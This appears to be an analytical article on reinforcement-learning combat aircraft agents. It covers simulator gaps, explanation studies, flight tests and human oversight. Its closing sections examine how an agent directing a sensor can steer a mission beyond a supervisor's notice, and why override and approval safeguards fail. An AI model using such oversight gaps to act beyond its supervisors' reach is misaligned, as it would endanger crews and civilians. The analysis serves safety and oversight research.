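The first part picks the weapon or countermeasure, *a*_d, based on the situation *s*. The second picks the flight controls, *a*_c, using that choice and a code, *q*, from a short list of maneuver patterns that the agent learns during training. The aircraft must keep its lock on the target after launching a missile, so a wrong turn wastes even a well-timed shot. Only the second part receives the code, so most of the method's direct effect is on how the aircraft flies after the decision.

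The curriculum started the agent behind an unarmed opponent, then gradually introduced weapons and less favorable positions. In the final tests, the agent eliminated an unarmed scripted opponent in 94.8 percent of fights, a more capable scripted one in 90.8 percent and an armed, learned one in 76.8 percent. (The paper describes the second opponent as armed in the text but unarmed in a caption.) The best competing method scored 87.8, 77.6 and 65.4 percent. All four competing methods were learning methods trained with the same curriculum, so the comparison is fair. But none of them fired by a simple rule, such as shooting whenever the simulator allowed it, so the study doesn't show how much the agent gains from learning when to fire.

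Jung and colleagues also report that the agent needed the same number of missiles per elimination as its competitors or fewer. According to the text, each defeat counts as five missiles, but according to a caption, the number covers only successful fights. If defeats do count, a higher win rate alone lowers the number. For example, two agents that both use three missiles per win would score about 3.5 and 3.7 at win rates of 76.8 and 65.4 percent.

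### What the simulators leave out

Many agents in this field get far more information about the enemy than a pilot would. Half of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate use no radar. Several others show the agent every opponent and use the radar only to lock on and guide missiles. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly assume perfect information and keep all aircraft at one altitude. BVR Sim does simulate radar, but it models electronic warfare, terrain and weather incompletely. Part of the reason for these simplifications is that the performance of military radars is usually classified, so open research can't reproduce it, according to Pierron and Lahire, one of whom works for the fighter manufacturer Dassault Aviation.

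None of the three main studies includes a civilian or neutral aircraft. If 4 enemy and 16 neutral aircraft were present and an identification system were right 95 percent of the time, it would on average label 3.8 enemies and 0.8 neutrals as hostile, so about one in six "hostile" aircraft would be neutral. If shooting down an enemy earned 1 point, firing at an aircraft with that label would raise the expected score only if the penalty for hitting a neutral one were below 4.75. An agent trained only with correct labels has no incentive to learn this caution. The standard policy in BVR Sim also has no action for requesting a second identification, so it can only fly differently or hold fire.

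In the team fights studied by Selmonaj and colleagues, the low-level policy that fires the cannon observes only its own aircraft and the nearest enemy, so it can't detect a friendly aircraft crossing the line of fire. The commander observes the nearest friend's position but doesn't control when the cannon fires. The reward also has no term for hitting a friend.

The scoring makes these problems worse because it mostly counts enemies destroyed. Under the measure that Jung and colleagues use, an agent fails if it correctly holds its fire for three minutes and goes home. Tests for a firing agent should include missions where it should not shoot at all, and should report shots at neutral and friendly aircraft separately from wins.

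The agents were also tested against familiar opponents. Jung and colleagues used the same opponents for training and evaluation, and the policies in BVR Sim faced an opponent that followed a fixed rule. In the team fights, the enemy changed how often it used each behavior, but not the behaviors themselves. As with the U-2 agent, good scores against such opponents may not carry over to an enemy that changes tactics. *AgilePE* (2026) describes the same weakness for drones that chase and evade each other. BVR Sim can support self-play, which might help, but Sun and Tan leave it to future work. A harder test would freeze the finished policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The policy's loss rate would show how much an enemy could gain by studying the agent.

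Most published scenarios also use the same aircraft on both sides, and many assume perfect communication within a team. An agent trained this way may never learn when to refuse a fight it is likely to lose.

### Would an explanation help a supervisor?

A human who can cancel a shot needs a way to tell good shots from bad ones. Researchers have proposed several kinds of explanation to support this judgment, but there is little evidence that they help.

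*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares the reward for the agent's chosen action with the rewards for the alternatives, averaged over 1,000 episodes. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned more than any alternative would have. This comparison can help a developer find mistakes in training. But it uses the same reward that trained the agent to shoot, so it can't reveal that the reward was wrong or that the target was an airliner. A supervisor also can't use an average to assess a particular shot. The study didn't test the explanations on people.

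Hierarchical agents allow a simpler explanation because a supervisor can see whether the commander has chosen "attack" or "defend". Selmonaj and colleagues report how often the commander chose each, but leave to future work an analysis of which circumstances lead to which choice. From the label, a human can tell that a shot may be coming, but not why.

The closest evidence about professional supervisors comes from air traffic control. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers commented aloud as they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. The display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case, the controllers could tell that an agent was too cautious because it was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots.

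A similar display for a firing agent could show which track it was about to shoot and what the identification was based on. The controllers had plenty of time, though. An aircraft flying 12 knots faster than another gains a nautical mile on it in five minutes, and the policy in BVR Sim makes 750 decisions in that time. These were also early design sessions, with no comparison group working without the display.

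Other studies have better designs but easier settings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to find the causes of an agent's failures. Its participants were non-experts answering an online survey about a crafting game, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to stop a missile. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading explanations, some of which contained invented details. Including false explanations is a good idea because a supervisor who believes a fluent but false explanation may be worse off than one who gets none.

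Both methods would suit a firing agent. Testers could show pilots a series of proposed shots, some of them mistakes, and measure which ones they cancel. They would have to count bad shots allowed and good shots cancelled separately. Suppose an agent proposes 100 shots, of which 10 are mistakes. Without explanations, pilots cancel 6 of the bad shots and 9 of the good ones, making 13 errors. With explanations, they trust the agent more and cancel only 4 bad shots and 2 good ones, making 8 errors. The pilots are more accurate and probably happier with the system, but the agent now fires 6 bad shots instead of 4.

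## From simulation to a real aircraft

An agent that wins 80 percent of its fights in one simulator may not do as well in a real aircraft. How well its behavior transfers depends on how much the real aircraft, sensors and opponents differ from the simulated ones. Companies and air forces have flown learned agents on several jets since 2022 to test this, but they have published far less about how well the agents performed than about what they flew.

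### Why a winning policy can fail in flight

Many air combat agents train with the opponent's exact position and speed, which no sensor can supply. If two position measurements taken one second apart each have a typical error of 50 meters, the speed calculated from them has a typical error of about 71 meters per second. A policy trained only on exact speeds may react to these errors as if they were maneuvers. Tracking software can smooth out the errors, but it then needs several measurements to detect a real turn, so the policy reacts late.

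Delays in the aircraft itself cause another kind of trouble. Suppose a policy corrects an error *x* in the bank angle by rolling at *K* times the error, and the aircraft responds τ seconds later:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-K\,x(t-\tau)$$

In a simulator with no delay, a larger *K* always removes the error faster, so training favors abrupt corrections. With a delay of τ seconds, the error dies out only if *K*τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. A policy with *K* = 10 per second that removes the error in the simulator makes the aircraft swing past the correct angle a few times before it settles if the delay is 0.1 seconds. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, the same policy makes the swings grow.

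The simulated aircraft also only approximates the real one. The mismatched flight controller in BVR Sim was an extreme case, but even a small error matters if training exploits it. If the model slightly overstates how tightly the aircraft turns at low speed, the policy will learn to slow down and turn.

A neural network also produces an action for every input, even inputs unlike anything in its training, and its output doesn't mark those cases. NASA ran into a related problem in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, which flew a network that kept learning in the air. Flights from 2006 to 2008 compared the aircraft's handling with and without the network, including during control surface faults. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists unpredictable behavior in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the challenges. The agents described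 below apparently learned only on the ground, which prevents them from learning bad behavior in flight but also from learning to fly a damaged aircraft.

### Varied simulators and ground tests

Designers can make a policy less dependent on one simulator by changing the simulator from mission to mission. Before each training mission, a program draws the aircraft's mass, the delay, the sensor noise and other values at random from chosen ranges. If ξ is one such set of values, training maximizes the expected return averaged over all the sets:

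$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[V^{\pi}_{\xi}(s_0)\right]$$

If the delay in the bank-angle example varies between 0 and 0.2 seconds, any *K* above about 7.9 produces growing swings in some of the missions, so training settles on gentler corrections. The resulting policy corrects more slowly than it could on an aircraft whose real delay is 0.05 seconds. The method also doesn't help with differences that no designer thought to vary. Lockheed Martin's missile-evading agent, described below, trained in random simulations of different environments, and only the best versions flew, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*.

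Engineers can narrow the ranges by measuring the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a model of the X-62A, a modified F-16 used in most of the flights described below. The model's developers identified the aircraft's behavior, including time delays, from flight tests under various conditions and combined the results. Each new flight can improve such a model. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says data from the X-62A improves both the algorithms and the vehicle models "at a remarkably fast pace".

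Before takeoff, engineers can also run the agent on the aircraft's own computers while a simulator supplies the sensor messages. This catches messages in the wrong units, commands that arrive late and computers that are too slow. It can't catch a mistake in the aerodynamics, because the simulator still uses a model to calculate how the air affects the aircraft.

### Limits in the air

A separate program can keep the agent within a safe region, whatever the policy commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested one such program, Guardrails, on the X-62A.

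Reacting to the present distance from a boundary would often be too late. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second in a 60-degree bank turns with a radius of about 3.7 kilometers, so it has to start turning well before it reaches a fence. Guardrails therefore keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver now. The maneuver is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path, *h*, determines how the program mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

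$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

The constant β sets how early the program intervenes. If β is 0.01 per meter, the backup maneuver has a weight of 5 percent at a margin of 300 meters, 61 percent at 50 meters, and 100 percent at zero.

In September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test, the aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. Another test limited the load on the pilot to 4 g. The pilot pulled for far more, and the program never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

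Singletary and colleagues attribute the excess to lag in the actuators. Their model includes a simple kind of lag that can't overshoot, and their argument that capping the command is enough depends on this. The real aircraft therefore slightly exceeded a limit that was mathematically guaranteed in the model. A fraction of a g does little harm, and engineers can leave a margin for it. The larger gap in the evidence is that a human was flying. The 2024 study put a similar program around a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. In April 2026 the Air Force tested "enhanced safety rules" for autonomous aircraft on the X-62A in a project called Have Holidays. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the project but gives no results.

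The last safeguard is a safety pilot, who sits in the aircraft and can take control from the agent. This works only if the pilot notices a mistake in time and the aircraft can carry a pilot. In July 2023, AFRL flew a learned agent for three hours on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, and relied on several layers of safety software instead.

### The jamming-support test of 2023

Lockheed Martin (2023) announced a test in which learned agents positioned two L-29 jet trainers to jam a radar. The agents issued headings, altitudes and speeds, and pilots from the University of Iowa flew the jets accordingly. The pilots could stop following the instructions if they felt unsafe or if an agent's instructions would take a jet outside acceptable operating conditions.

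A jammer works best near the line between the radar and the fighter it protects, because the radar's beam then points straight at it. If the beam is two degrees wide, a jammer 40 kilometers from the radar has to stay within about 700 meters of that line. Lockheed Martin reported that the agents kept "a very tight tolerance" on the first day and that the radar never got a track on the fighter, but gave no distances. The company called the mission simulated but did not say whether that included the radar, the fighter and the jamming signals.

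The pilots' skill would have hidden most problems caused by delay or an inaccurate aircraft model. The test is therefore evidence that learned positioning can carry over to real aircraft, but very weak evidence that an agent can fly one.

### The X-62A dogfights

Agents were flying the X-62A themselves by then. The aircraft belongs to the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, and DARPA used it in its Air Combat Evolution program. Defense One (2024) reported 21 test flights from December 2022 through September 2023.

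The early flights used simulated adversaries and weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the program manager, said the team had no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal (DARPA, 2023). DARPA's announcement did not list the differences, although they would have been the most useful information about transfer from simulation to flight.

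In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the team progressed from defensive to offensive maneuvers, then to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot who waited until then almost no time to correct the approach.

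Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the agent. Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but this statement doesn't cover the other flights. In 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode along during another simulated fight, with maneuvers of up to 5 g. Task & Purpose reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

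The agents did not have to find their opponent. According to The War Zone, Hefron told reporters that perception was always going to be difficult, so the plan was for a data link to pass information between the two aircraft. In July 2026 Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the manager of DARPA's follow-on program, described the agents' information as "perfect". The dogfights were a demanding test of whether learned flying carries over to a real jet, but did not test whether an agent can cope with a sensor. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* still listed real-world sensors and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A lacked.

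Nor were they a contest. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could safely test such agents in air combat.

### The Gripen E flights of 2025

Sweden's Saab and the German company Helsing went further in their use of sensors. On May 28 and June 3, 2025, Helsing's agent Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea in scenarios beyond visual range. Helsing (2025) says a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

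Accounts of the first two of the three flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that they took place "via a simulator", while Saab (2025) counts all three as flights of the aircraft. The accounts would be consistent if the first two flights had a simulated opponent. Saab mentions a real opponent, a crewed Gripen D, only for the third.

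On that flight, Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors to track the Gripen D and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. An airborne early-warning aircraft gave both sides more target data and command information, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Saab varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs switched off the command-and-control data. This was a good test of transfer because it showed whether the agent could manage without outside help. But Saab did not publish the results with and without that data, or say how often Centaur won.

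Centaur had trained against itself in simulation, using simulated sensors. Antoine Bordes of Helsing estimated that it gained about 50 pilot years of experience in a few hours, according to *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025). That is 10,000 hours for a pilot who flies 200 hours a year, or 438,000 hours if Bordes meant 50 years of continuous flight.

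Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with Centaur, said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent, and that the pilots who still had a chance would soon lose it. He has more direct experience than almost anyone, but his company sells the aircraft and has released no scores to support his claim.

### Evading a simulated missile

In late 2025, a project called Have Remy put a Lockheed Martin agent in direct control of the X-62A aircraft for the first time. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reported that the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the agent took evasive action without the pilot controlling the aircraft. SlashGear adds that the pilots handed over control with a tablet and stood by to take it back.

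The maneuvers were real, and Lockheed Martin says the scenario required flying at the limits of what the X-62A could do. Errors in the aircraft model matter most at those limits. The rest of the scenario was easier than combat. Software generated the warning, so no real sensor could miss the launch or report a false one. Whether the aircraft "survived" also depended on a model of the missile, so a simulated missile that was unrealistically easy to evade would have made the agent look better in the air as well as in the simulator.

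Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points but does not state how many evasions succeeded. The project also tried out software that monitors how closely an agent's behavior in flight matches its behavior in simulation. That comparison is the most direct measure of transfer in any of these tests, but the company has not released the results.

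When the agent misbehaved in flight, engineers could recreate the behavior in the simulator, correct it and send an update to the aircraft, all within hours. This is an efficient way to develop an agent, but it makes the 100 test points harder to interpret. They may come from several versions of the agent, and a success by one version is little evidence that a later update didn't introduce a fault.

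### Intercepting a real aircraft by infrared

In April 2026, in a project called Have Heat, a Lockheed Martin agent on the X-62A intercepted a real T-38 jet trainer. A Legion Pod under the X-62A tracked the T-38 with an infrared sensor and passed the data to the agent, which flew the aircraft into position to attack. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights.

An infrared sensor detects heat and sends out no signals, so it doesn't alert the target, and jamming aimed at radars doesn't affect it. But it has no echo to time, so it measures direction more easily than distance. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force has said how the agent determined its distance from the T-38, whether the T-38 tried to escape, or how often a safety pilot intervened.

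DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) contrasts Have Heat with earlier tests that relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. The contrast is accurate for the X-62A, but Centaur had used a fighter's own sensors against a real aircraft the year before. Have Heat's advance over the 2023 dogfights was that the target no longer had to report its position to the agent.

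### The arithmetic of 27 intercepts

Suppose the agent attempted exactly 27 intercepts, all succeeded, and each had the same independent chance *q* of failing. A run of 27 successes then has probability (1 − *q*)²⁷. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at one-sided 95 percent confidence:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/27}\approx0.105$$

Even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10 percent. The agent would need 299 successes in a row to bring that upper limit below 1 percent.

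But the intercepts were probably not independent. Those on the same flight shared weather, sensor calibration and probably the version of the agent. In the extreme case, where all the intercepts on a flight succeed or fail together, there were effectively only eight trials. The same calculation with 8 in place of 27 gives a limit of 31 percent.

Lockheed Martin reports how many intercepts the aircraft carried out but not how many attempts failed, so the record may not have been perfect. If three of 30 attempts failed, the limit would rise to about 24 percent, even if every attempt were independent. The company also doesn't define a successful intercept. Twenty-seven successes would be more impressive under a strict definition than under a loose one, such as getting within a few miles behind the target.

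Eight flights are enough to show that the pod, the agent and the flight controls can work together against a real aircraft, which was the stated objective. They are too few to support the claim by Ron Fehlen, who runs the division behind the agent, that it does so "reliably", at least in the sense a pilot would want. This doesn't mean the agent was unreliable. Any failure rate from these flights would apply only to conditions like those at Edwards in April, with a T-38 as the target.

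### VENOM and its cockpit switch

The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind test aircraft, but in July 2026 an agent took control of one of the F-16s that the Air Force is converting under a program named VENOM. There are six of these F-16s, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. According to AFMC's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, pilots first flew the converted jets in June to check that they flew safely, after months of ground tests and simulation work going back to 2024.

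The conversion kit connects to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the jet's core software. DARPA (2026) says a pilot can switch between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". On the first AI-controlled flight, the pilot took off, gave control to the agent, and took control back for the landing. DARPA has not said how long the agent flew or what maneuvers it performed.

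### Using a sensor and aiming one

An agent that decides where a sensor looks is harder to transfer to a real aircraft than one that only flies using the data it receives. Its simulator must also accurately model what the sensor would detect in every direction the agent might choose, including how often it would miss something.

| Test | Target or threat | Source of the agent's data | Did the agent aim a sensor? |
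|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming support, 2023 | Radar, possibly simulated | Unpublished | No; it issued flight cues |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data link | No |
| Gripen E, third flight, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Onboard sensors, plus an early-warning aircraft | Not reported |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated warning | No |
| Have Heat, 2026 | T-38 | Infrared pod | Not reported |
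| VENOM, 2026 | None reported | Unpublished | Not reported |

Centaur probably doesn't point the radar. Felstead lists its outputs as maneuvering, attacking targets and communicating with other platforms. It is less clear whether the agent operated the sensor in Have Heat. The War Zone wrote that the X-62A could "spot and track" aircraft autonomously. A spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that in earlier tests human operators had locked onto the targets while the agent flew. But Lockheed Martin describes the pod as tracking targets while the agent flies the aircraft, so ordinary software may have searched for the T-38.

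Flying and operating sensors aren't entirely separate tasks, because a fighter's sensors turn with the fighter. An agent that turns away from its target may lose the track, and training can teach it to avoid that. This still involves much less sensor control than choosing which of two parts of the sky to scan. On the U-2, ARTUµ controlled the radar while a human flew. None of these later flights has clearly had an agent do both jobs, though VENOM could. Valpiani said the team had automated both "flight controls and sensors" on the F-16, but DARPA hasn't reported whether the agent used the sensors in July.

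### What AIR is meant to measure

The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program. AIR aims to build an agent that can fight beyond visual range in a team of aircraft under realistic conditions. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the flights will test how well agents work under the "uncertainty, deception and degradation" that human pilots face. The agents will have the same sensors and communications as the rest of the F-16 fleet, and no more information than a pilot would have.

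He described a sequence much like a pilot's training. Agents will start with dogfights, then fight one opponent from increasing distances, then two against two, and finally four against four. At some point they will also face electronic warfare and simulated weapons. A new human pilot needs perhaps one to two years to become proficient at the four-against-four stage.

Valpiani also said that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI in air combat used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. Have Heat, which flew in April but became public only after he spoke, is at least a partial exception, since its agent used a real sensor to follow a real aircraft. AIR will also use simulated weapons.

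DARPA wants AIR to improve the "predictivity" of its models, which presumably means how well simulation forecasts what happens in flight. The program could measure this by publishing a forecast before each series of fights and comparing it with the result. If simulation predicted that an agent would win 80 percent of its fights and it won only 24 of 40, the shortfall would be more than three standard errors, strong evidence of a fault in the simulator. Smaller gaps would be hard to detect with only a handful of jets, because reliably telling a true win rate of 75 percent from the predicted 80 would take about 400 fights.

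By July 2026, DARPA had put more than $132 million into AIR and trained agents in thousands of hours of simulation, according to Aerospace America. The agency declined to name the contractors that developed the agents. It has reported that an agent controlled an F-16 in flight, but has not published a forecast or a score.

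## Who is in charge when the agent commands the mission

The pilot of a VENOM F-16 can take the controls back from the agent with a switch. An agent that operates a sensor is harder to supervise, because the pilot relies on that sensor to tell whether anything is wrong. It can steer a mission without using the flight controls or a weapon, because it decides what the crew sees.

In the earlier belief-state example, there is a 20 percent chance of an unseen fighter to the north, and an empty sweep lowers it to about 7 percent. If the pilot's threshold for turning back is 10 percent, the pilot can continue after an empty sweep. If the agent uses the radar to image a valley instead of sweeping north, the chance stays at 20 percent and the pilot should turn back. But a simple display shows an empty sky in both cases, and a pilot who assumes that the radar has searched the north will continue either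 way. In the second case, the agent has in effect decided that the aircraft will continue, though it gave no order and the display showed nothing false.

A display could show how long ago the radar last searched each part of the sky, which would fix this problem. Other choices are harder to show. If the agent takes a sharp image of one suspicious truck but not of another, the crew will probably discuss a strike on the first, and nobody will know what a sharp image of the second would have shown.

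### Three safeguards and their gaps

Designers can limit which equipment the agent has access to, require a human to approve its decisions, or let a human override them afterwards.

Limits on access, like those on the U-2 agent, work without anyone having to monitor them. But they don't cover what an agent does with its own equipment, or how people react to the results. What the agent found or missed could still have affected whether the U-2's pilot turned or flew on.

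Approval can stop a bad decision before it does harm, provided the human has the time and information to recognize it. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on drones that accompany crewed fighters, describes how a pilot who rapidly receives a list of targets from a drone may overlook a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly labeled as a threat. Even an unhurried pilot can judge only what is on the list. If the agent proposes four launchers as targets but has not searched a fifth valley, the pilot may approve all four without knowing there was anywhere else to look.

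An override lets the agent work at full speed until something goes wrong. The override fails when the human doesn't notice the mistake, or when the harm is done within a second or two. It also can't recover lost information. A pilot who sends the radar back to the northern sky still can't find out where a fighter was half a minute ago.

### Fifty decisions before a correction

Consider an invented case in which an agent reallocates the radar every 0.5 seconds. The pilot, who is also flying, looks at the radar display every 20 seconds and needs 5 seconds to judge whether the agent is using the radar sensibly. If the agent starts neglecting the north just after one look, the pilot sees the problem at the next look and corrects it 5 seconds later. The number of decisions that pass in the meantime is at most

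$$N=\frac{20+5}{0.5}=50$$

A fighter approaching at 300 meters per second covers 7.5 kilometers in those 25 seconds. If the mistake starts at a random moment and the pilot recognizes it at the first opportunity, the average is 30 decisions. A pilot who recognizes it only half the time needs one extra look on average, which raises the average to 70 decisions and removes the upper limit.

The 25-second delay matters more than the number of decisions made during it. An agent that decides every 0.1 seconds would make 250 decisions before the correction, but if all of them point the radar at the same valley, the harm is the same. If the pilot looks every 10 seconds, the longest delay falls to 15 seconds, but judging the radar then takes up half the flight instead of a quarter.

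The other two safeguards change the delay and the pilot's workload. The access limit could be a small program that takes the radar away from the agent whenever any sector has gone 10 seconds without a sweep.

| Safeguard | Longest delay before correction | Pilot's time | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 25 seconds, if the pilot spots the mistake at the first look | A quarter | Anything the display doesn't reveal |
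| Approval of every decision | None, if the pilot spots the mistake | All of it, and the radar makes one decision every 5 seconds instead of ten | Options the agent never proposed |
| Forced sweep | 10 seconds, or 20 decisions | None | Mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for |

Having the pilot approve every decision is clearly impractical here. The forced sweep takes little effort and would have prevented the mistake in the opening example, but a program like this only prevents mistakes that someone has foreseen. It makes sense to put the foreseeable limits in software and save the pilot's attention for the rest.

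A human can also give the agent general instructions instead of approving or correcting individual decisions. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people in a simulated reconnaissance game. Each participant flew one aircraft while an agent flew another. The participant could leave the agent on automatic, set its priorities (which quarter of the map to search and whether to approach enemy weapons), or override it with a specific destination. The agent followed hand-written rules and was not trained with reinforcement learning.

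Before playing, one group read a six-page description of the agent, another practiced with it, and a third did neither. The readers adopted sophisticated strategies fastest, but they played more cautiously, which kept them from high scores. Those who had practiced took more risks and experimented more with the control modes, although they reported a weaker understanding of how the agent worked internally. In interviews, participants said it helped most to know how the agent chose its targets and what it could do better than they could. Most found its formulas too complicated to use during play. All participants had played video games regularly and none could get hurt, so the readers' caution might be an advantage in a real aircraft.

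### Software that directs pilots

In August 2025, the U.S. Air Force and Navy let Starsage, a program from the American company Raft, do part of an air battle manager's job during a joint exercise. Fox News reported that pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took direction from it.

The exchanges Fox News describes were more modest than that. When the pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and a simulated sensor feed, then announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When the pilots later asked for a threat assessment, Starsage gave a "picture call", a brief description of enemy formations, and reported one group of five aircraft. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) likewise describes pilots consulting the program about their flight path and nearby enemies. Neither account includes an order to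 turn or attack. Still, a picture call can influence a fight without such an order, because pilots plan around the enemy formations it describes.

A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask Starsage to call that person in. This was better than the override in the radar example because the supervisor had no aircraft to fly. The arrangement may not last if the software succeeds. Shubhi Mishra, Raft's chief executive, told Fox News that one human battle manager helps several pilots, while each pilot could have a separate Starsage agent. If one supervisor checked eight agents in turn, at 5 seconds each, each agent would be checked every 40 seconds and could go 45 seconds without a correction.

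Most public information about Starsage comes from Raft, which says the program tracked live aircraft with "near-perfect accuracy" on another occasion but gives no figure. In August the sensor feed was simulated, so the program didn't have to cope with the missing and false tracks of a real one. Mishra claimed the technology would have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. But Fox News pointed out that the helicopter's crew never heard an instruction to pass behind the airliner because another transmission blocked it. A faster controller using the same radio could have had the same problem, though it might have warned the airliner's crew.

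Starsage is not known to use reinforcement learning. Raft says Starsage mimics how human battle managers make decisions, and describes the companion platform as a combination of AI agents and language models. Raft does not mention an agent learning from reward in either description.

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa have tested several ways of dividing authority between people and learned agents. In their 2023 jamming test, the agents directed human pilots, who could refuse. Lockheed Martin trained those agents by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward that depended mostly on completing the mission.

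The 2024 trials did not put software in charge of a pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes the first of them, in which the agent flew an L-29 jet directly against a virtual adversary. Each flight contained eight test cases, from head-on fights to evading a missile. Tom Schnell, who runs the Iowa laboratory, said the system "performed even better in live flight than in simulation", which suggests that the simulator underestimated the agent. The company mentions "learned behaviors" without naming the training method.

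In a later test that year, a human took the commander's place. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) reports that a battle manager aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s. The AI agents then decided how to fight, sending commands straight to the L-29s' autopilots and working together to engage two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. Lockheed Martin doesn't say whether the battle manager also had to approve each shot.

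The company's general policy is that humans stay "on-the-loop" with final decision-making authority. A human on the loop usually supervises the agent and can override it, but that authority is useful only if the human can intervene in time. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* reports that the battle manager rode in the L-39, which suggests that someone else was flying it. A fighter pilot who commands drones may have no one else to fly the plane. Michael Atwood, an executive at the drone maker General Atomics, tried controlling another aircraft by tablet from a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" at the same time.

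### An assistant that only advises

Murdock, from the California startup Beacon AI, has much less authority than any of these systems. According to Anews, it flew 20 hours over five flights aboard three U.S. Air Force KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026. The portable device reads data from the aircraft's electronics but controls nothing, and the company says all operational decisions stay with the crew. Segye Ilbo's *스타워즈 R2-D2 현실화?*, relaying an Axios report, says Murdock guides crews through checks during taxi and takeoff, helps them plan routes and monitors their fatigue. No public account says it uses reinforcement learning.

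Advice can still shape a mission. Beacon AI offers a routing system designed to avoid threats and bad weather. A crew can reject a suggested route, but it needs some independent knowledge of the threats to know when it should. The accounts of the 2026 flights don't include how often crews followed Murdock's advice or how often it was right.

A trial at the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School should provide firmer evidence on a similar assistant. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI* describes software that Stanford researchers put on an iPad to search manuals and emergency procedures for the pilot. Twenty-four test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through safety scenarios with and without the software, so each student's performance without it can serve as a baseline. The researchers were still analyzing the results in January 2026.

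### When people accept bad advice

A crew that accepts everything an adviser suggests has handed over the decision, regardless of who the company says has authority. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

Its effect can be very large even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and the share that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. A crew might get to know an agent in a similar sequence, first in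 demonstrations that go well and then in conditions where it makes mistakes.

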